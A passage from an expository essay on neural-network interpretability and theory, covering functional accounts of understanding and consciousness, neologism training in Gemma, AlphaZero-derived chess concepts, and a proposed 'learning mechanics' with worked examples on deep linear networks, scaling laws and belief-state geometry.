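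Someone who defines psychological words by function can make the same argument about networks. If planning means settling on an outcome and choosing earlier steps to suit it, Claude 3.5 Haiku planned its rhyme. Dehaene and Naccache apply this reasoning to consciousness. In their view, being conscious of information means that it has entered the workspace, "nothing more, nothing less", so a machine could in principle be conscious of information too. They think Claude has many of the ingredients, though they warn against comparing it too closely with people.

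Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz make a case of this kind for understanding in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). They treat understanding as a matter of seeing connections and divide it into three tiers:

- *Conceptual understanding* connects the different appearances of one thing. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is a plausible example.
- *State-of-the-world understanding* connects facts and keeps track of changes. Dehaene and Naccache mention a network trained only on written chess moves, whose activations contain a map of the board.
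- *Principled understanding* replaces a list of memorised facts with a procedure that connects them, as the networks that learned modular addition did.

Each tier refers to something researchers can look for inside a network, so the claim that a network has reached it can be false. The tiers also fit the view of several philosophers that understanding requires a person to grasp how facts depend on one another. But Hills would also expect someone who understands addition to explain it in their own words, which the tiers don't include. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a good explanation of addition, but it didn't describe what the network had done.

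All such definitions may leave out what matters most. Butlin and colleagues point out that scientists developed global workspace theory by comparing conscious with unconscious states in people. That comparison can't show whether consciousness also requires something both kinds of state share, such as a living brain. Similarly, someone who had only compared struck and unstruck matches in ordinary air might conclude that a match needs only striking to burn, and would not discover that it also needs oxygen. A workspace may make the difference between conscious and unconscious states in a human brain without being enough to make a network conscious.

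They also use a distinction that the philosopher Ned Block drew in 1995. Information is access-conscious if it is available for reasoning, action and speech, and a state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. The J-space results are evidence of access. Butlin and colleagues say the results should also modestly raise our estimate of the chance of experience, though they remain very uncertain about it. Dehaene and Naccache expect the question of experience to disappear once scientists have fully answered the question of access. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside explanation of the method, concludes that the results don't show whether Claude has experiences.

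When Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest J-space directions while Sonnet 4.5 was describing its own stream of consciousness, the descriptions remained fluent but became mechanical and detached. The same thing happened when the network described the feelings of a person opening a letter from someone she had not heard from in years. The directions seem to supply the language of experience for any subject, so the effect of removing them doesn't show that the network's reports about itself were true.

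Using these words literally is safest where the definition is narrow and readers are unlikely to add to it. "Planned the rhyme" already qualifies, since few readers will infer that the network felt anything about the result. "Workspace" could qualify if further experiments show one shared mechanism behind the J-space. "Desperate" is much further from qualifying. A reader who learns that a network is desperate will expect the state to last and to feel like something, but Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence that it lasts and make no claim about whether it feels like anything. There is also no equation to fix the meaning of "desperate", as there is for "spin" in physics.

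Beckmann and Queloz don't think human words fit networks well. They argue that networks often run several mechanisms side by side for the same task, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it added 36 and 59, and that this makes networks' understanding radically different from ours. Instead of asking whether networks understand, yes or no, they would rather develop concepts that suit networks.

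## Can networks be described in terms of their own?

Beckmann and Queloz would like concepts that suit networks. Some researchers look for them by coining words for things that networks represent but people have no name for. Others are working on a theory of how networks learn, whose terms would get their meaning from equations, as "spin" does in physics.

### Words for what people have not named

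*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that people and networks divide up the world differently. In the second game of a 2016 Go match, the program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move and went on to win. Hewitt and colleagues suppose that AlphaGo had recognised some general pattern on the board for which players still have no word.

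Hewitt and colleagues expect problems even where a familiar word seems to fit. In 2017 OpenAI reported a unit whose activation roughly followed whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a "sentiment neuron". They would write "sentiment" with a small M, for "machine", because whatever the unit responds to probably differs from sentiment in ways that nobody has worked out. This is a milder version of McDermott's G0034, since it keeps the human word as a clue and adds the M as a warning not to infer too much from it.

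A new word also has to be general enough to use and specific enough to be informative. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would be too specific to be useful, while "thing" is so general that it conveys almost nothing. Hewitt and colleagues compare the chair example to a complete mechanistic account of a network, and "thing" to tests of its output alone.

One objection to coining new words is that existing words can describe anything if the description is long enough. Hewitt and colleagues largely accept this, but point out that a person without the word "house" would have to repeat the description every time and could not form the word "houseboat". New words are therefore a convenience, though perhaps one that people cannot do without. Without the word "fork", a chess player would have to explain each time that one piece was attacking two others, and would find it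 hard to discuss plans that involve three forks.

Another objection is that networks' concepts will come to match ours as networks improve. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the two sets of concepts should grow further apart once networks surpass people, since people don't yet know how to do what such networks do.

### Teaching a network a new word

A language network first turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. Hewitt and colleagues add a new token and train only its embedding. They put the token into ordinary requests, such as "Give me a ___ answer", and pair each request with one response of the kind they want and one of the usual kind. Training adjusts the embedding until the network is more likely to produce the wanted response than the usual one. When a request doesn't contain the new token, the network behaves exactly as before.

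One of the new words stands for variety. In a test of it, Google's Gemma had to guess a whole number from 1 to 9. Random guesses would find the right number within ten tries 69 per cent of the time (1 − (8/9)¹⁰ ≈ 0.69). Gemma guessed 5 and 7 far more often than the other numbers, so even after 100 tries its chance of finding the right one was only about 20 per cent. When the request included the new word, Gemma's guesses varied much more and its chance of success rose sharply.

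That word expresses a human concept to the network. To get a word for one of the network's own concepts, the researchers had Gemma score its own responses, then trained a word for "good" on the contrast between high-scoring and low-scoring responses. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When they asked for one that was "extremely not" good, it declined to give a recipe and mentioned hazardous ingredients. The refusal makes sense because refusals were often among the responses Gemma scored lowest. But the effect was modest. Over 50 responses of each kind, the average scores were 3.8 out of 5 for "extremely" good and 3.2 for "extremely not" good.

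In a sequel, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery, short answers and wrong answers. They measured how much each word closed the gap between Gemma's usual behaviour and the training examples. For instance, Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the examples of single-sentence answers averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98 per cent of that gap, which works out to answers of about two sentences.

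The researchers also asked Gemma what the new words meant. Gemma had received examples but no definitions, yet it described answers of the "wrong" kind as showing "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". The researchers tested such descriptions by substituting them for the new word in requests and checking whether Gemma behaved the same way. For the longer descriptions, they first had Gemini, a stronger network, condense Gemma's answers to twelve questions into one instruction.

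| Concept | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The percentages show how much of the gap each one closed, so a figure above 100 means the effect was stronger than in the examples.

In an informal trial, researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word for single-sentence answers, and its list included "lack". No English speaker would ask for "a lack answer" to get a short one, but when the researchers did so, Gemma's average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median answer from a version of Gemini that had never been given the new word also fell, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

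This test measures whether a description has the right effect on a network. "Lack" shows that a description can have that effect without making sense to a person. Most of the words also taught Gemma a new name for something people already understood, such as brevity. The least human concept was an answer to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. Few people could recognise such an answer, but anyone can now request one with a word trained for it. When the request used that word, 67 per cent of Gemma's responses qualified, compared with 28 per cent when the researchers gave five examples instead.

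### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

Chess is a better place to look for concepts that people lack, because strong players can try them out. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from its activations. This is some evidence against the premise that networks and people think in different terms, though AlphaZero may also have concepts that players lack.

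Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for those. They treat a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activation space. To find candidates, they compare a line of play that AlphaZero prefers with one that it considered and rejected, and look for a direction that separates the two. They then apply two filters:

- *Teachability.* They train a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplify the concept. The concept passes if this version then chooses the stronger version's move more often in other positions of the same kind.
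- *Novelty.* The concept passes if it is hard to build from the patterns that appear in AlphaZero's activations when it processes human games.

They tried the surviving concepts on four grandmasters who had each won a world championship title. The players first solved a set of positions unaided, then studied AlphaZero's choices in those positions, and finally solved new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

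The players were tested on new positions, so memorising AlphaZero's moves alone would not have helped them. But there were only four players, and if each had been as likely to improve as to get worse, all four would have improved by luck one time in 16. A second group studying AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions would help separate the effect of the concepts from that of practice. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero, which is a good but imperfect guide to strong chess. In the 2025 journal version, Schut and colleagues call the result a small-scale proof of concept.

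### Does using a concept amount to understanding it?

Choosing the right move in a new position is close to one of the abilities that Hills requires, drawing the right conclusion in a similar case. Hills would also want the players to say in their own words why the move is good, and Woodward would want them to say what change on the board would make it bad. Someone who had learned to recognise such positions by sight might choose well and fail both tests. Grandmasters probably do better, since they can work out what follows from a move and judge the result by the usual standards of chess. If so, they understand why the move is strong, but that doesn't mean they understand AlphaZero, which may have arrived at the move in another way.

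The person who types a trained word into a request is in a weaker position. She can get Gemma to produce answers to which Gemini assigns high probability, but she can't say what those answers have in common. Hewitt and colleagues write that understanding and control are often closely linked, but she has control with very little understanding, much like the person who can only put numbers into the gas formula.

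New concepts still depend on old ones. Hewitt and colleagues borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people can learn what lies just beyond what they can already do, and think Schut's study was more likely to succeed because it taught champions. A beginner would probably have learned nothing from the same positions. Although the grandmasters had to know chess first, they learned from positions and moves, and didn't need to liken the concept to anything outside the game. If they understood it, their understanding was not relative in Derman's sense.

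### A mechanics of learning

New concepts form a theory only once there is an account of how they are connected. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, April 2026) argues that parts of a theory already exist for deep learning, which is the training of networks with many layers. The paper calls this theory "learning mechanics", because it would describe how weights move during training as mechanics describes how bodies move. It points out that researchers know every ingredient of training and can record every number at every step. The obstacle is that the ingredients interact in complicated ways.

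They offer five lines of evidence, each with a counterpart in physics:

| Line of evidence | Example from networks | Example from physics |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified cases that people can solve exactly | Networks whose units only multiply and add | The hydrogen atom |
| Limits in which details drop out | Layers with infinitely many units | A gas with infinitely many molecules |
| Simple laws found by measurement | The error of large networks falls predictably with size | Kepler's laws |
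| Training settings that researchers can analyse separately | A step size chosen on a small network also works on a large one | The number that predicts whether flow in a pipe is smooth or turbulent |
| Behaviour shared by different systems | Image generators of different designs draw nearly identical pictures from the same random noise | Critical points |

The second line shows that a simplification can remove feature learning. In one version of the limit with infinitely many units, each weight hardly moves during training. That makes the mathematics easy, but it also means that the network's activations for a given input stay as they were at the start, so the network learns no new features. In another version, researchers scale down the network's output more strongly, so the weights have to move further to compensate, and the network does learn features. Simon and colleagues report that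 real, finite networks can behave either way, depending on the same choice of scale.

They also set seven requirements for the finished theory:

- *fundamental*: it follows from a first-principles description of training;
- *mathematical*: it makes unambiguous quantitative statements;
- *predictive*: simple, repeatable measurements can confirm or refute it;
- *comprehensive*: it covers training, activations and final weights in a single picture;
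- *intuitive*: it offers simple insights rather than technical complexity;
- *useful*: engineers can rely on it, and so can people who work on AI safety;
- *humble*: it says explicitly where it fails.

"Fundamental" is close to one condition for a self-standing theory, that its claims follow from stated principles, and "humble" is close to another, that it includes an account of its limits. "Intuitive" is close to what de Regt calls intelligible. None of the seven requires the theory to avoid comparisons.

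### A network that learns strong patterns first

The simplest solvable case is a deep linear network. It has several layers, but its units only multiply and add, without the step that turns negative sums into zero. A single layer could compute the same outputs, but Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that the extra layers change how the network learns.

Suppose a network has two inputs that vary independently and by the same amount. The first output should be 4 times the first input, and the second output should equal the second input. The first relationship is a strong pattern, with strength *s* = 4, and the second is a weak one, with *s* = 1. Each input leads to its output through two weights in a row, *u* and *w*, so the network multiplies that input by *a* = *uw*. Training has to bring *a* from nearly zero up to *s*.

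If training reduces half the average squared error, ½(*s* − *a*)², in very small steps, the weights change at these rates:

rate of change of *u* = *w*(*s* − *a*)

rate of change of *w* = *u*(*s* − *a*).

Each weight moves in proportion to the other, so learning is slow while both are small. If the two weights start out equal, *a* grows at the rate 2*a*(*s* − *a*). Starting from a small value *a*₀, it follows the curve

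*a*(*t*) = *s* ÷ (1 + (*s*/*a*₀ − 1)e^(−2*st*)).

Here *t* is the number of training steps multiplied by the size of each step. With a step size of 0.001, one unit of *t* is 1,000 steps. If *a*₀ is 0.01 for both patterns, the network learns them as follows:

| *t* | Strong pattern learned | Weak pattern learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 3% |
| 1 | 88% | 7% |
| 2 | 100% | 36% |
| 3 | 100% | 80% |
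| 4 | 100% | 97% |

The strong pattern is half learned at *t* = 0.75 and the weak one at *t* = 2.30. With only one weight per pattern, *a* would grow at the rate *s* − *a*, and both patterns would be half learned at about *t* = 0.69. The second layer is therefore the reason the strong pattern is learned first. We can also use the formula to predict what would happen under other conditions. For example, if *a*₀ were 0.0001, the patterns would be half learned at *t* = 1.32 and *t* = 4.61, so smaller starting weights widen the gap between them.

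In larger problems, a pattern is a combination of inputs that goes with a combination of outputs, and the network again learns the strongest patterns first. This order may help it perform well on new data, since the strongest patterns are often real and the weakest are often noise. If training stopped at *t* = 1 in the example, the network would have learned most of the strong pattern and hardly any of the weak one.

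The exact solution assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and that the starting weights already line up with the patterns. Real networks meet none of these conditions exactly, and their units are not linear. Simon and colleagues note that ordinary networks also tend to learn simpler functions before more complex ones, but so far this is mostly a resemblance to the linear case. Physicists can use a grid of spins to calculate a property of xenon because they can show why the differences between the two don't matter. Nobody has an equally general argument connecting linear networks with ordinary ones.

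### Laws without a derivation

Scaling laws have the opposite strengths, because they describe large working networks but nobody can derive them. They concern a network's loss on text that it has not seen, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. If a network has *N* weights, and neither data nor computing time holds it back, its loss is roughly

loss = *c* ÷ *N*^α,

where *c* and α are constants that researchers find by measurement. In the language networks that Jared Kaplan and colleagues studied in 2020, α was about 0.076. Ten times as many weights then multiply the loss by 10^(−0.076), or 0.84. If a network with 10 million weights has a loss of 4.0, one with 100 million should have 3.36, and one with a billion 2.82. Halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many weights. Similar laws relate loss to the amount of data and of computation. They are useful to a company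 that has to decide what to build before it can afford to try everything.

According to Simon and colleagues, nobody knows why the loss follows a power law or what determines the exponent. Some researchers look for the answer in the data, for example in how the frequency of facts and skills declines from common to rare. Others think the network's design and training method also matter. No theory yet lets researchers reliably calculate the exponent from a dataset and a network design in realistic settings.

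The law also doesn't describe what a network has learned. If the average loss falls by 0.5, the loss on every token may have fallen slightly, or the loss on one token in ten may have fallen by 5 while the rest stayed the same. The average is the same in both cases, but in the second the network may have acquired a new ability, such as adding numbers.

Another law has a partial explanation. When researchers train ordinary networks on all the data at every step, the curvature in the steepest direction climbs to about 2/η, where η is the step size, and then stays near it. Near a minimum, the error as a function of one weight looks like a bowl with some curvature *k*, and each training step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − η*k*. If η is 0.1 and *k* is 15, the factor is −0.5, so each step overshoots the bottom but ends up nearer to it. If *k* is 25, the factor is −1.5, and each step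 ends up further away. The boundary between these two cases is at *k* = 2/η, which is 20 in this example.

Simon and colleagues describe a detailed account of why the curvature stops rising there. When a network begins to oscillate in the steep direction, the oscillations push it towards flatter regions. The earlier rise in curvature has been observed in realistic networks but not yet explained.

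### A shape predicted in advance

Scaling laws describe a network's performance, and the linear case describes a very simple kind of network. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) is about a transformer's activations, and starts from a theory of what the best possible predictor would have to track.

Imagine a machine with three hidden states. At each step it has a 90 per cent chance of staying in its state and a 5 per cent chance of moving to each of the other two. It then prints a letter. In state 1 it prints A with a probability of 85 per cent, and B and C with 7.5 per cent each. States 2 and 3 favour B and C in the same way. A reader who sees only the letters can't be sure of the state, but probability theory tells her how confident to be:

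| Letters so far | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| A | 85% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| A, A | 97.5% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| A, B | 35.5% | 59.3% | 5.2% |

To get the last row, she starts from the row for A. After one more move, the chances for the three states are 77.25, 11.375 and 11.375 per cent. She multiplies these by the chances of printing B in each state, which are 7.5, 85 and 7.5 per cent, and rescales the results to add up to 100.

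Since the three numbers in a row add up to 100, each row is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about the state. Each new letter moves the point towards one of the corners by a fixed rule. The points for all possible texts therefore form a fractal. The pattern consists of three distorted copies of itself, each of which consists of three smaller copies, and so on.

Researchers can draw the fractal before they train a model. They trained a transformer to predict text from a source of this type and recorded its activations for all the inputs. They then looked for a linear map from the activations to a plane, and found one that closely reproduced the predicted fractal. Closer matches were associated with lower loss.

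The researchers chose the map to fit the prediction, so we should expect some agreement. But a linear map can only turn, stretch and flatten an arrangement of points, and it has far too few adjustable numbers to create a fractal for thousands of different inputs. The network was also trained only to give odds for the next letter, yet it ended up with an arrangement from which one can read the odds for the hidden states.

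The theory has an advantage over most work with features, where researchers name a pattern after they find it. It predicted a complicated shape that could have failed to appear. However, making such a prediction requires knowing the source that generates the data, and nobody can list the hidden states behind English. The theory also specifies what a good predictor has to track, but not how the layers calculate it. Two networks could contain the same triangle and produce it by different procedures, as the small networks with two inputs did.

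### Do these results stand on their own?

None of these results is a theory of networks in general, but one can still ask how far each is self-standing:

| Result | Keeps its content without comparisons | Follows from stated principles | Comes with an account of its limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep linear networks | Yes | Yes | Yes, but few real networks fall within them |
| Scaling laws | Yes | No | In part, from experience with other networks |
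| Belief-state geometry | Yes | In part | Yes, it needs a known source and a good predictor |

"Belief" is a word from human life, but here "the probabilities of the hidden states, given the letters so far" can replace it with no loss of meaning. The entry is "in part" because probability theory establishes only that a perfect predictor needs these probabilities. Researchers observed in experiments that training leads a network to arrange them so that a linear map can recover them.

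These results easily meet Derman's condition, but the other two are hard to meet. Researchers know the exact rule by which the weights change, so they can describe training without likening it to anything else. It is harder to derive something interesting about a large network from that rule.

### Averages, toy cases and a borrowed name

A network's loss and curvature don't help explain why it searched for credentials. Simon and colleagues accept this. They want a theory of coarse, average quantities, and compare a theory of everything in a network to a map as large as the world. They doubt that mathematics alone could ever capture meaning. People can't, for instance, write a formula that tells cats from dogs by the values of the pixels, which is why they train networks to do it.

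A second complaint is that the solvable cases are primitive compared with a large language network. They reply that a theory of the parts can be useful long before there is a theory of the whole. Their best example is the choice of step size. In a network set up the usual way, the best step size shrinks as layers get wider, so engineers would have to search for it again on each large network. Theory led to a different way of scaling the network's weights and settings, which keeps the best step size nearly constant. Engineers can then find it on a small network and use it on a large one. The underlying mathematics concerns infinitely wide layers and doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary widths, but experiments have confirmed a prediction it makes about real networks.

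The name "mechanics" is a comparison with physics. Simon and colleagues liken weights to positions in space and the slopes that guide training to forces. Their results don't depend on this comparison, since the formula for *a*(*t*) contains no forces. Their forecast relies more on it. They observe that physics advanced through solvable cases, limits and simple laws, find the same in the study of networks, and conclude that a mechanics of networks will follow too.

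Finance also has solvable cases, limits and regularities, many of them developed by people trained in physics. Derman, one of those people, still thinks finance contains only models. Simon and colleagues could reasonably reply that nobody knows the rule by which prices move, while everyone who trains a network knows the rule that updates its weights. That makes a theory of training more likely than a theory of markets. It doesn't show that the theory will be simple, since the rule for adding up forces between molecules is also simple and turbulent water is still very hard to predict.

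### Physics or biology?

Simon and colleagues propose that learning mechanics be the physics of networks, mechanistic interpretability their biology, and the study of a network's abilities, personality and goals their psychology. They consider mechanistic interpretability still mostly qualitative and heavily reliant on human judgement. Its researchers usually assume that features are directions in activation space, that only a few are active at once, that each mechanism sits in a particular part of the network, and that complex mechanisms consist of simpler ones. A theory of training could show when these assumptions should hold or fail. It might also supply a formal definition of a feature, which the field lacks.

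Work on modular addition shows how theory and the study of trained networks can help each other. Nanda and colleagues found the waves by taking a trained network apart, without a theory that predicted them. This gave theorists a specific result to explain, and several have since derived such waves mathematically in simplified networks. Simon and colleagues hope for more of this. They adapt the saying that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution, suggesting that the mechanisms inside networks may only make sense in the light of training.

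People who prefer the biological approach can accept all of these results, but they doubt that much of what matters will follow from them. Nanda expects few elegant laws, and biologists have cured diseases without deriving the behavior of organs from physics. Lillicrap and Kording are closer to the physicists because they try to understand networks through the rules used to train them.

Evolution fits neither side neatly. Charles Darwin introduced natural selection by comparing it with pigeon breeding, but biologists can state the theory without mentioning breeders. It explains in its own terms why animals have the organs they have. Yet nobody can use it to work out the anatomy of a particular animal, so biologists still have to dissect it. A theory of training might similarly explain why certain kinds of mechanism arise in networks, but researchers would still have to find out which ones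 a given network has.

How much dissection remains to be done depends on how similar trained networks are. If networks with different starting weights learn the same mechanisms, researchers can study one carefully and apply the results to the rest, and theorists have something definite to derive. Simon and colleagues cite many findings that large networks represent things in similar ways, even when one is trained on pictures and another on text. They also cite work from 2026 in which the apparent similarity depended heavily on how researchers measured it, and they list finding the right measure as an open problem. Whether the networks that learned addition share a mechanism depends on the level of detail, as the dispute over the clock and the pizza showed.
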